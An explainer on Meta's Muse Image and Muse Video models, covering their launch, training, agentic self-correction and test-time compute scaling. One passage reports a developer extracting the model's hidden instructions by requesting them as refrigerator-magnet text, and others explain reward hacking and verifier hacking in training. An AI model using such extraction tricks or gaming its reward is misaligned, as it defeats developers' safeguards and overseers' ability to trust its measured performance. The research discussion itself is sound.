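# Meta's Muse Image and Muse Video generation models

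## What Meta announced in July 2026

Muse Image and Muse Video are generative AI models from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Muse Image makes pictures from written descriptions and edits existing photos, and Muse Video makes video with sound. Both come from Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that has run Meta's AI work since the summer of 2025. Meta first announced the two models on 7 July 2026, when it launched Muse Image and previewed Muse Video, which was not yet available.

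Most of what outsiders know about the two models comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), a blog post credited only to the lab. According to the post, Muse Image was available on launch day in the Meta AI chatbot app, on the meta.ai website, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and in WhatsApp in "limited countries". Meta did not list the countries, but India was apparently not among them, since Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* reports finding no new image features in WhatsApp there.

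In a second announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta addressed ordinary users. It promised more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories and free use for "everyday creation", with higher limits for paying subscribers. Meta planned to bring the model to Facebook and Messenger later, and to advertisers within weeks through Advantage+ creative, one of its advertising tools. Outside developers had no access at first, and Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) reported that Meta was still deciding whether to offer them the model. Axios also described an option, on by default, that let users include photos from public Instagram accounts in generated images. Meta withdrew it three days later.

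Meta gave no release date for Muse Video beyond "coming soon". Two days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was releasing both models. TNW's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* more accurately reported that the video model was expected in the coming months.

### The other products with the same name

Meta has used the name Muse for a family of models and then for a product that is not a model, which causes a lot of confusion.

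| Name | What it is | Public debut |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Language model behind the Meta AI chatbot | 8 April 2026 |
| Muse Image | Model that makes and edits pictures | 7 July 2026 |
| Muse Video | Model that makes video with sound | 7 July 2026 (preview only) |
| Muse | Personal assistant that acts on a user's behalf | 8 September 2026 |

Muse Spark came before Muse Image and Muse Video. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a "natively multimodal reasoning model", meaning that it takes in pictures as well as text and works through intermediate steps before it answers. It is also a closed model, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) treated as a change of strategy, because Meta had let anyone download its earlier Llama models. Muse Image relies on Muse Spark, and the two models share tools and plan a picture together.

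The assistant runs on Muse Spark and arrived five months after it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and make purchases, using a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's launch post doesn't mention Muse Image or Muse Video, and an article from the autumn of 2026 that uses "Muse" alone is most likely about the assistant.

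### From Emu to Muse

Muse Image is the first image model from MSL, but Meta had an earlier one. In September 2023, Meta unveiled Emu, short for Expressive Media Universe, at its annual Connect event (Meta, 2023). According to Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), Emu generated the images for AI-made chat stickers and for two Instagram editing features, Restyle and Backdrop. Meta also showed a series of research systems for video, ending with Movie Gen in 2024, but ETCentric's *Meta Previews Its Vibes AI Video Generator for Social Sharing* noted that much of this work never went beyond research.

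The reorganisation that produced the Muse models began on 30 June 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) described the internal memo in which Meta's chief executive put the company's AI research and product teams, along with a new lab for the next generation of models, under a single organisation, MSL. Alexandr Wang headed MSL with the new title of chief AI officer. He had run the data-labelling company Scale AI and came to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with that company. The memo also listed 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

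While it developed new models, Meta bought technology from other companies. Wang announced the first of these deals on 22 August 2025, writing that Meta would license the "aesthetic technology" of Midjourney, a company with a popular image generator. Engadget's *Meta is licensing Midjourney's AI image and video tech* (2025) reproduces his post. The phrase is rather vague. The Decoder's *Meta licenses Midjourney's "aesthetic technology" to improve visual quality of future models* pointed out that Wang spoke of a research collaboration, and that Meta might or might not run Midjourney's models directly.

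The other supplier was Black Forest Labs, a German start-up. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025) put the price at $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second. Those figures come from one unnamed person, and neither company would comment. Wang confirmed the relationship itself when Meta opened Vibes, a feed of AI-made video, later that September. He wrote that the early version relied on Midjourney and Black Forest Labs "while we continue developing our own models behind the scenes" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *Meta is launching Vibes*). In February 2026, Fortune (2026) still counted Meta among the companies whose image features ran on Black Forest Labs' models.

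Muse Image is the model Wang's team had been developing. Axios reported at launch that it would take over image generation in Meta AI. Meta names neither supplier in its two July announcements, so it is unclear whether any licensed technology went into the model.

### How a model makes a picture

Many image generators use a method called diffusion, which starts from random noise. To train one, engineers add noise to a real picture with a caption and have a neural network estimate that noise so that software can subtract it. They do this for an enormous number of pictures and at every level of noise, from faint grain to pure static. To generate a picture, the trained network starts with static and a user's caption. It removes a little of the noise, takes the result as its next input, and repeats until a picture is left, with the caption guiding every step.

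Emu worked this way, with a shortcut that is now common. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, which is a lot to clean up many times over. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) therefore used an encoder, a network that compresses the picture into a grid of 128 by 128 positions with 16 numbers at each, or about 262,000 numbers in all. Emu removed the noise from this grid, and a decoder turned the clean grid back into pixels. The Emu team chose 16 numbers per position because designs that kept only 4 lost fine detail, especially in small objects.

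The main alternative uses methods from language models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and it writes by predicting one token after another. An encoder can also turn a picture into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list that together describe the picture. To generate a picture, the model predicts these tokens in sequence, or fills in many blanks at once, and a decoder converts the full set into pixels.

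Meta has not said which method Muse Image uses. In its technical post Meta writes that the model spends text tokens on reasoning and visual tokens on generation. That hints at the second method without settling it, because engineers also use the word "token" for the noisy patches that some diffusion models clean up. The post contains no description of the architecture at all, and no parameter count. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their total is the usual measure of its size; the part of Emu that removed noise had 2.8 billion.)

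According to a machine-written Chinese summary on the aggregator site TraeAI, the models have 12 billion parameters, were trained on a billion clips, and use a diffusion architecture. None of this appears in Meta's post, which the site copies directly below the summary. The 12 billion figure is best treated as invented unless Meta publishes something to support it.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

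Meta says Muse Image and Muse Video share a pretraining base, but it does not give the base's size. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the network learns from a very large collection of examples what things look like and which words go with them. Emu was pretrained on 1.1 billion captioned pictures.

Pretraining alone tends to produce a model that can make a good picture but often doesn't. Meta's clearest published demonstration of this is the Emu project. Dai and colleagues started with billions of images, cut them to 200,000 with automatic filters, and then had annotators choose 2,000 of exceptional quality. They trained the pretrained network a little further on those 2,000, stopping early because training longer on so few images would have narrowed its range. They then showed people pairs of pictures made before and after this step. On a standard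 set of prompts, people found the later picture more appealing 82.9% of the time. The 2,000 images are unlikely to have taught the network much that the 1.1 billion used in pretraining had not. The team's explanation is that the network already had the ability, and the extra training restricted its output to the better part of what it could do.

That second stage still trained the model to imitate finished pictures, but reinforcement learning (RL) does not use them. The model makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and over many rounds the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. This makes RL suitable for skills where nobody has written down the right steps, such as deciding when to look something up before drawing it. Meta reports that Muse Image learned during RL to write and run code for accurate plots and QR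 codes.

Meta published some evidence of how much reinforcement learning (RL) improved Muse Spark. With more RL, the model became steadily more likely to succeed on its first try, and to succeed at least once in 16 tries. Accuracy also improved on tasks that Meta had kept out of the training, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised answers. Meta has released no comparable training curves for Muse Image. The same team plausibly used similar methods, but a picture of a café, unlike a mathematics problem, usually has no correct answer, so the Muse Spark results are weak evidence about Muse Image.

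### What an Elo rating means

Developers mostly measure image models by asking people which of two results they prefer, because there is seldom a correct picture to compare with. Meta reports many of its results as Elo ratings, which come from competitive chess, but does not explain the ratings.

The idea is to give every model a number such that the gap between two numbers predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. The expected win rate of the first model is

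expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first model's rating minus the second's. With equal ratings the gap is zero and each model should win half the votes. A gap of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), which is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of votes. At 200 points the share is about 76%. Small gaps mean very little to someone looking at a single pair of pictures: a lead of 20 points corresponds to about 53% of votes, barely better than a coin toss. For comparison, the 82.9% preference in the Emu experiment would correspond to a gap of about 270 points, if one counts every other answer as a loss.

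Only the difference between two Elo ratings has a meaning. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating from one set of comparisons cannot be compared with a rating from another. Meta's July post contains two kinds of Elo scores. Some come from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two unnamed models, and where Muse Image ranked second at the time. Others come from Meta's internal tests, which compare versions of Muse Image with each other. A gain of 50 points in the internal tests would mean that people prefer the newer setting about 57% of the time, but it would not show how Muse Image's standing against its competitors had changed.

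## How Muse Image plans, uses tools and corrects its own drafts

Meta describes Muse Image as an agent, meaning that it works on a request in several steps and chooses each step based on the earlier ones. It can write a plan, search the web, run code, draw a draft, inspect the draft and change it. This is usually called agentic image generation. Most image generators instead turn a description into a picture in one pass, without checking it for mistakes.

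Meta's main evidence is a set of worked examples. Each one lists the steps with short first-person notes and shows some of the intermediate images. The notes read like summaries of the model's reasoning. They leave out the code that ran and its output, so they are better evidence of what the model tried to do at each step than of whether it succeeded.

### A poster with a working QR code

In Meta's first example, the user asks for a scene in the style of a Korean comic, with a young woman scanning a QR code on a poster for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Muse Image plans the scene, then writes code that generates a QR code for meta.ai and opens the resulting file to confirm that it scans. It then draws the woman, the poster and the conference hall. In the first draft she is looking at the poster, but people look at their phones when they scan a code, so the model redraws her looking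 at her phone and tries to leave everything else unchanged.

Muse Image needs to run code to make a QR code because the colour of every black or white square carries information, so the pattern has to be exactly right. Most of a picture can vary a little, as when a tree has an extra branch. An image model can learn from its training pictures that QR codes have three large squares in the corners and speckle in between, but those pictures don't show it which squares to fill in for a particular address. A few lines of ordinary code can work that out perfectly by following an exact procedure.

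QR codes tolerate some damage. The procedure adds check bytes, which it calculates from the address using Reed–Solomon coding. A phone uses them to find and correct wrong bytes, and needs two check bytes for each wrong one. The QR standard offers four levels of protection, which allow for errors in roughly 7%, 15%, 25% or 30% of the bytes. Meta doesn't give the level in its example, but at the 25% level the address, which has 15 characters with its prefix, fits in a grid of 25 by 25 squares. This grid holds 22 bytes of content and 22 check bytes, each made up of eight squares, so a phone can still read it with 11 bytes wrong.

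That limit is generous for damage in one spot, such as a coffee stain or a logo. The same number of wrong squares does far more harm when scattered over the grid, because a single wrong square spoils its whole byte. If each square had an independent 3.5% chance of being wrong, about a quarter of the bytes would be wrong on average, which is the limit. An image model that guessed at the pattern would get about half the squares wrong.

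According to Meta, Muse Image conditions on the rendered figure, meaning that it takes the picture of the code as an extra input when it draws the scene. It therefore apparently redraws the code rather than just pasting it in. Redrawing could introduce new errors, though error correction would presumably absorb a few of them. In the log, Muse Image scans the code file before it draws and revises the scene, and no note mentions scanning the finished poster. Meta promises ordinary users "functional" QR codes but gives no figure for how often they work.

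In a second example, Muse Image again uses code for the part that has a right answer, this time in mathematics. The user wants a poster of two fractals, shapes with detail at every scale. Muse Image computes them in Python, saves them as a plain two-panel image, and then arranges that image on a poster in the Swiss style of the 1950s. According to developer documentation from the reseller Runware, the model also calculates a layout before it draws, so that charts and tables are properly structured.

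### Looking things up before drawing

Muse Image similarly searches the web for facts. One of Meta's examples is an infographic on the giant-impact hypothesis, which holds that the Moon formed from debris after a body called Theia struck the young Earth. The model looks for existing diagrams and reputable sources, reviews them, and plans a vertical sequence covering the timing of the collision, the orbits, and the evidence for and against the hypothesis. It then writes a long prompt specifying six stacked panels, cinematic lighting and the wording of the labels, and refines the prompt before generating the image.

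All the fact-checking in this example happens before the picture is drawn. This helps prevent a common failure in which an image model invents a plausible date or puts the stages in the wrong order. It doesn't help when the planner gets a label right but the drawing process garbles it, and the log contains no step that would catch that error.

One note in the log describes "drafting the exact prompt for the image generator", which suggests that the part of the system that plans is separate enough from the part that draws to write instructions for it. Muse Spark takes part in the planning, so it is unclear how much of it Muse Image does itself.

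Three months before Muse Image arrived, the Meta AI chatbot could already generate a picture and then examine it with other software, at least when a user asked it to. When Muse Spark came out in April, the software developer Simon Willison asked the chatbot which tools it had, and it described 16 in detail. *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026) reports that they included web search, a sandbox (an isolated computer) for running Python, and an image generator that saved its pictures to the same sandbox. Another tool could locate and count the objects in a picture. Willison had the chatbot generate a raccoon wearing rubbish as a hat and then analyse the picture with Python. He guessed that the pictures came from Emu or an update of it.

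### Games and websites with Muse Spark

Some of Meta's examples produce something other than a picture. In one, the two models build a version of 2048, a puzzle about sliding and merging tiles, with pictures of the user's cat on the tiles. Meta's log shows the system drawing a cream Persian as a newborn kitten, a teenager and an older cat with silver around the muzzle. It converts six such pictures to text so they fit in a single web page, then goes through a checklist of controls, scoring, animations, and win and loss screens.

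In another example, the system draws a flipbook of two fighters frame by frame. It tries to keep the clothes, lighting and room constant while one fighter throws a punch and the other dodges. This is difficult because any small change in them between frames shows up as flicker.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities* (2026) reports that Muse Image calls on Muse Spark when its own coding isn't good enough for the request. That fits the examples, though Meta says only that the models "integrate" for this kind of work.

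### Correcting a draft

In the example that Meta presents specifically as self-refinement, Muse Image corrects a plain error. The user wants a glossy magazine page that combines a fashion portrait with a proof of the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, S = n(n + 1)/2. Muse Image finds reference pictures and lays out the page, but its draft omits the division slash from the formula. A reader who took the remaining 2 as a multiplier would get 220 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, instead of 55. The model restores the slash, checks the surrounding text, and looks over the page once more before presenting it.

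This is a local edit, which Meta says is for fixing a small mistake in an otherwise good draft. When larger parts are wrong, Muse Image can discard the draft and generate a new one. If drawing again would probably fail the same way, it can also change tactics, for example by searching for a fact or writing code. Meta shows no labelled example of a fresh start or a change of tactics, and it doesn't report how often the model uses each.

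The model can correct a mistake only if it notices it. A missing slash is fairly easy to catch because the model can compare the text with a formula it knows, but errors in anatomy are harder. *Agentic Retoucher for Text To Image Generation* (2026) describes a portrait with a six-fingered hand that a model for interpreting images judged plausible, even after the researchers had highlighted the hand. The researchers attribute such failures partly to training that rewards a general match between picture and text, and partly to the model's knowledge of the world, such as the fact that people have five fingers on a hand, which can override what is in the picture.

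Models also tend to approve of their own work. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGRPO*, tested this on BAGEL, an open model that can interpret and generate pictures. They had it make a sunny scene of a hand holding scissors that cast a shadow on a wall. When they asked BAGEL whether the picture matched the request, it said yes, although the shadow was wrong. It identified the shadow only when they told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked it to find them. Muse Image may well have overcome this problem, but Meta doesn't report how often it catches its own mistakes or how often it changes something that was already right.

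### Did self-refinement emerge by itself?

Meta says, "We didn't design this behavior." It says the behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning because revised pictures were better and therefore earned a higher reward. The press mostly repeated this explanation and attributed it to Meta, as The Decoder did in *Muse Image is technically impressive*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could plausibly teach the model to correct its drafts without an explicit rule. Suppose the model attempts a request many times during training, and in a few attempts it happens to look at its draft and fix something. If the reward depends only on the finished pictures, those attempts will tend to earn higher rewards, and RL will reinforce all the steps that led to them, including checking the draft. After enough rounds, the model revises its drafts routinely.

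But RL can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. Before self-refinement could help, Muse Image had to be able to take its own drafts as input, reason about them in text, edit them, and call tools. Meta states in the post that it supplied the tools, and it presumably built the other abilities too. A network trained on large amounts of human writing has also been trained on many examples of people correcting themselves. "Emergent" is therefore best read as meaning that nobody at Meta set out to reward or demonstrate self-correction specifically. That would still be an interesting result, but a much smaller one than a model inventing the idea of checking its work.

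Other parts of the agent's behaviour plainly did have designers. In an example where the system refurnishes a bedroom with second-hand pieces from Facebook Marketplace, the log mentions loading a "shopping skill" and following its "room restyle workflow". Someone must have written that workflow in advance. Muse Image also works under hidden written instructions. Utomo (2026), in *Meta's Muse Image*, quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News who got the model to reveal them by requesting a picture of all the previous text in refrigerator magnets. Utomo doesn't reproduce the instructions, so it is unclear whether they tell the model to review its drafts. (The same developer took the visible reasoning as a sign that Muse Image draws by predicting tokens. That doesn't follow, since BAGEL also writes out its reasoning and then generates the picture by a method closely related to diffusion.)

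### How such training can work

Academic researchers have published many papers on training image models to revise their drafts, and these show what RL contributes and what people usually have to add. None of them describes Muse Image, and Meta may have done things very differently.

In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL in two stages. First they had it imitate 29,529 worked examples in which one outside model criticised a picture and others drew and edited it. After this stage BAGEL nearly always followed the procedure of inspecting the picture, writing a diagnosis, and then either editing or stopping. But it repaired only 20.59% of the pictures that started out wrong.

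In the RL stage that followed, the software generated one first draft for each request, and the model tried 16 different series of revisions from it. Using the same draft prevented the model from scoring well through a lucky first attempt. An automatic checker scored every picture between 0 and 1, and RL favoured the series of revisions that beat the group's average. The repair rate rose to 64.94%. On GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right colours and places, accuracy rose from 72% after the first stage to 84%. Nearly all the gain came from the revisions, since the first drafts had hardly changed.

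The team has a good explanation for the size of the jump. Before RL, BAGEL made at least one correct repair for 78% of the failing pictures from the training set when given 16 tries at each. It could already fix most of its mistakes but did so unreliably, and RL taught it to choose the repairs that worked. The Emu team reached a similar conclusion about its 2,000 hand-picked images. If Muse Image is anything like BAGEL, RL probably made it reliable at corrections it could already make occasionally.

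Fan and colleagues did design the behaviour, however, and their reward shows how. With the scores for each picture in hand, it comes to

reward = final score + 0.3 × (all improvements) + 0.3 × (all improvements except the largest) − 0.5 × (all setbacks)

with another 0.5 off if the model stops while the picture is still wrong. Take a draft that scores 0.4. If one edit brings it to 0.9, the reward is 0.9 + 0.15, or 1.05. If the model goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.9, the total improvement is the same, but the smaller step of 0.2 earns a further 0.06, for a reward of 1.11. The two final pictures are equally good, and the model earns more for getting there in two steps. Fan and colleagues included this bonus deliberately, because they wanted a model that keeps correcting. Under such a reward, nobody could fairly call repeated self-correction undesigned. Under a reward that consisted of the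 final score alone, Meta's description would be reasonable. Meta has not published its reward.

The *AlphaGRPO* experiments come closer to Meta's account, because Huang and colleagues used RL without first training the model on worked examples. With self-refinement, their version of BAGEL scored 83.9% on TIIF-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow instructions, and beat the original model by 5.8%. This suggests that a model can learn to correct itself better without demonstrations. But the team still set self-correction as a task, giving the model an earlier picture and having it diagnose the errors. They also gave the lowest reward in the group to any revision that failed to improve on the earlier picture. Meta makes the stronger claim that its model started revising without being set that task.

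The same team found that scores depend heavily on how one asks for them. They generated two pictures for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", one of them with the wrong arrangement. A model that rated each picture for overall quality gave both 0.848, so RL with that score would not have favored the correct one. When the team instead asked whether the tree partially hid the bench, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score, the wrong picture got 0.592 and the right one 0.914. Meta writes that better pictures earned more reward, but it has not described the scoring procedure that determined which pictures counted as better.

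Most of the other published systems also begin with worked examples. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) started with 10,000 of them, then used RL to improve its model's ability to spot and fix errors. *Planning Generated Images In Stages*, a paper from Meta, fine-tuned BAGEL on 62,000 examples to plan and revise a picture in stages, which raised its GenEval score from 77% to 83%. Whether anything from that project went into Muse Image is unknown.

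Researchers also tend to add terms to the reward to prevent unwanted behavior. *GenAgent* (2026) rewards steady improvement across a whole series of drafts to discourage reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by reflecting only superficially. *ToolArtist* (2026) scores both the final description the model writes for its picture and the picture itself. It also penalizes the model for never drawing anything, because training could otherwise produce a model that only searches. Work on this kind of search is very recent. In March 2026, *Gen-Searcher* (2026) still described RL for search agents that make knowledge-heavy pictures as unexplored.

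Meta's account would be unusual among these projects, which all either trained on examples of self-correction, set it as a task or rewarded it directly. It could still be true, because Meta can afford far more RL than a university group and had Muse Spark, a capable reasoning model. Meta hasn't published the most useful evidence, which would be a graph of how often the model revised its drafts as RL went on, starting from the first round. It also hasn't said which requests it used for RL, or whether the earlier training data included corrected drafts, perhaps from Muse Spark or another company's model.

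### Two internal comparisons

Meta tested web search and self-refinement in two separate ablations, which are experiments that compare a system with and without one of its parts. It charts the results as win rates and reports that Muse Image improved with each feature. The text of the post gives no figures and leaves out how many prompts Meta used and who or what did the judging.

How much search helps would depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Meta reports that it improves factual accuracy on prompts that need knowledge, especially of current events. A web search adds little to a request for a cat on a sofa, so search could produce a high win rate on hard factual prompts and still have almost no effect on what most people ask for.

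The self-refinement comparison has a different weakness. A model that revises uses more computation than one that stops at its first draft, so some of the improvement might come from the extra computation rather than the revision itself. Meta addresses this separately by comparing longer reasoning with best-of-N, in which the model draws several pictures and keeps the best. Outside developers can now run a rough version of the self-refinement comparison because, according to the reseller documentation in Pika's *Muse Image*, they can choose a "high" setting that refines a picture over several passes or a "low" one that returns it after one, at the same price.

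Neither ablation is evidence for or against the claim of emergence, because a feature that engineers had planned would also raise the win rate.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, a widely available image generator introduced in April 2026, worked in this way about eleven weeks before Muse Image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation and can draw on live web data. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reported that the model can also double-check its output. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro already reasoned before generating images.

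Meta writes at length about code, including plots, QR codes and games, while OpenAI mentions only web search as a tool in its card. OpenAI promoted sets of up to eight pictures from one prompt with consistent characters, such as manga pages. It reserved the extended results of thinking mode for paying subscribers, whereas Meta launched Muse Image free for everyday use. In its card, OpenAI doesn't claim that any of these abilities emerged by themselves or explain how it trained the model to reason about pictures.

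The Decoder tried both of OpenAI's modes, with and without thinking, on a deliberately awkward prompt in which a horse rides an astronaut behind a monkey sitting on a tiger. Both got the arrangement right, and the version with thinking looked more like a real photograph. This was only one prompt, but it suggests that a good image model can handle a complicated scene without the extra steps. Thinking should help more with a QR code or a diagram full of facts, where the model has something to calculate or look up.

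OpenAI has since replaced the model. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published on 8 September, it promises more accurate real-world content, but the announcement is mostly about sharper detail, better editing and waiting times up to 50% shorter. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, one of the two versions for developers, still takes longer over each picture to make it more precise.

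## What more computation per image buys

A trained image model can use more or less computation on a single request. Researchers call this test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used in training. Muse Image can use more of it to reason longer, make more tool calls or do more revisions. Meta reports that people prefer the resulting images, and that generating more images and keeping the best is a much less effective use of the same amount of computation.

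### Meta's scaling experiment

Meta ran Muse Image at increasing levels of "reasoning strength", a setting that makes the model reason more, call more tools and revise more often. According to Meta, Elo ratings from human preferences rose in an approximately log-linear way. This means that each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points:

Elo = a + b × log₂(computation)

where a is a constant and b is the number of points per doubling. Meta's text doesn't give b. If it were 20, five doublings would add 100 points, so people would prefer the picture that cost 32 times as much about 64% of the time. The next 100 points would take another factor of 32, or 1,024 times the original computation. Under such a relationship quality keeps improving, but the price of each further step multiplies.

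Meta adds up the text tokens used for reasoning and the visual tokens used for drawing, and writes that quality depends on the total. This can't be literally true, because Meta reports in the same passage that best-of-N produces worse results than reasoning with the same amount of computation. It may well be true, though, that a long plan and one drawing are about as good as a short plan and several revisions that use the same total. To test that, Meta would have to hold the total fixed and vary the mix. Raising the reasoning strength increases everything at once, so the experiment can't show which activity produced the improvement.

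In the chart's caption, Meta describes the source of the ratings only as an "internal ablation". It doesn't disclose the prompts, the number of votes, who voted, or how much computation each point represents. The number of votes matters because the steps between ratings could be small, and telling a 20-point gap from a tie with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,200 votes.

### The arithmetic of best-of-N

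Diffusion models can use more computation simply by removing the noise in more, smaller steps. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the gains typically flatten after a few dozen steps. More steps also don't help with an object that the model put in the wrong place early on. Best-of-N gets around this by starting each of N pictures from different noise. A judge, usually another model, then picks the best one.

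The table gives the expected quality of the winning picture, in standard deviations, if picture quality is normally distributed and the judge always picks the best one. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Pictures drawn | Expected best, above average | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
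| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 |

The last doubling, from 16 pictures to 32, adds about half as much as the second picture did. Very good pictures are rare, so the better the current best is, the less likely the next one is to beat it.

Each doubling adds less when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge's scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with true quality, the expected quality of the winner is r times the figure in the table. With r = 0.5, the first doubling adds 0.28 instead of 0.56, and the fifth adds 0.15 instead of 0.30. Reaching an expected quality of 1.03 then takes 32 pictures, compared with four for a perfect judge.

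Meta's chart is in Elo points, though, so the table alone doesn't explain the flattening. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved that best-of-N with perfect judging gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts, for any continuous distribution of quality. If one group has ten attempts and another has one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins 10 times out of 11, which corresponds to a 400-point gap. Every doubling therefore adds about 120 points, with no flattening as attempts increase.

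Best-of-N flattens on an Elo chart only if voters miss small differences or the judge makes mistakes. With the r = 0.5 judge and voters who never err, the first doubling of N adds about 56 points and the fifth about 33. The judge's mistakes leave random variation in the winners' quality that extra images don't remove, and the shrinking gains become small compared with that variation. Meta's finding that best-of-N "saturates quickly" therefore partly reflects the judge it used, which it doesn't identify. A poor judge would make best-of-N look less effective than it could be.

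### When the judge has preferences of its own

The calculation above assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. Real judges also make systematic mistakes, and drawing more pictures gives the model more chances to produce one that the judge wrongly scores highly. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. In one of their tests, they kept the pictures that an image classifier most confidently assigned to the requested category. The classifier scored each picture separately, without accounting for variety, so the selected pictures grew more alike as the search continued.

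Best-of-N can even get worse as N grows. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which performance fell once N passed 16. The experiment used 25% label noise, roughly the level of disagreement in real human preference data. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. As N grows, the winner comes from the very highest scores, so the result depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among those scores. If a few wrong answers get extremely high scores, Best-of-N will pick one of them when N is large enough.

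*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separated the problem of producing a good answer from that of recognising it, for language models. When automatic tests could check the answers, one model's chance of solving a software problem at least once rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. Where there was no automatic check, as is the case for most requests for pictures, common methods of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

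### Why revising a draft can do better

Another limitation of independent attempts is that even a perfect judge can't pick a correct picture if the set doesn't contain one. Suppose a prompt contains 20 requirements and the model meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only about one picture in 1,250 will meet all 20, so a set of 32 pictures has a 2.5% chance of containing one that does.

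A model that revises an image can keep the parts it got right. Its first draft has six mistakes on average. If each revision attempts one repair, succeeds 70% of the time and breaks nothing else, the model needs about nine revisions to fix them all. That makes about ten pictures, compared with more than a thousand if every attempt started from scratch.

The example favors revision because it assumes that the model notices every mistake and never damages the rest of the picture. BAGEL, the open model that tended to approve its own pictures, needs extra training before it can revise usefully. *UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that without this training, BAGEL's pictures quickly got worse as earlier drafts accumulated in its input.

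Tools can supply facts that generating more images can't. If a model lacks the result of last night's match, it can only guess the winner in each of 32 posters, and a judge that also lacks the result can't pick the right one. One web search can find it. Meta reports that reasoning and tool use "compound when combined", which is plausible because the model has to work out what to look up and how to use it. Meta gives no figures for this in the text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

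### What other researchers measured

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Lambda AI, is the closest independent counterpart to Meta's comparison. The researchers allowed the open model Qwen-Image a fixed number of pictures per prompt. In one condition, Qwen-Image generated the pictures independently and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the best. In the other, Gemini criticised each picture and decided whether to edit it, return to the previous version, start again or stop. The prompts came from ConceptMix, a benchmark that combines objects, colours, styles and positions. The table shows how often the final picture satisfied prompts with five to seven of these concepts.

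| Pictures per prompt | Drawn independently | Revised in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 52.1% | 69.2% |

Revision did clearly better, and from two pictures upwards its score rose by roughly 10 percentage points with each doubling, similar to the trend Meta describes. People generally agreed with the automatic grading. On 150 prompts from two benchmarks, they preferred the new method's pictures to the independent ones 58.7% of the time, a lead of about 61 Elo points.

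But best-of-N was still improving at 16 pictures in this experiment. The step from 8 to 16 added 7.3 points, more than any earlier doubling. The advantage of revision also depended on how difficult the prompt was. On prompts with a single concept, 16 independent pictures scored 92.8% and revision scored only slightly higher, at 96.1%. On prompts about texture, revision did slightly worse. Meta's result may likewise apply mostly to complicated requests.

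The quality of the critic also made some difference. On a sample of prompts, the revised pictures scored 69.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic, 74.0% with the stronger Gemini Pro and 66.3% with a smaller open model. When Jaiswal and colleagues removed the options to go back or start again, the score fell only to 67.3%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary edits.

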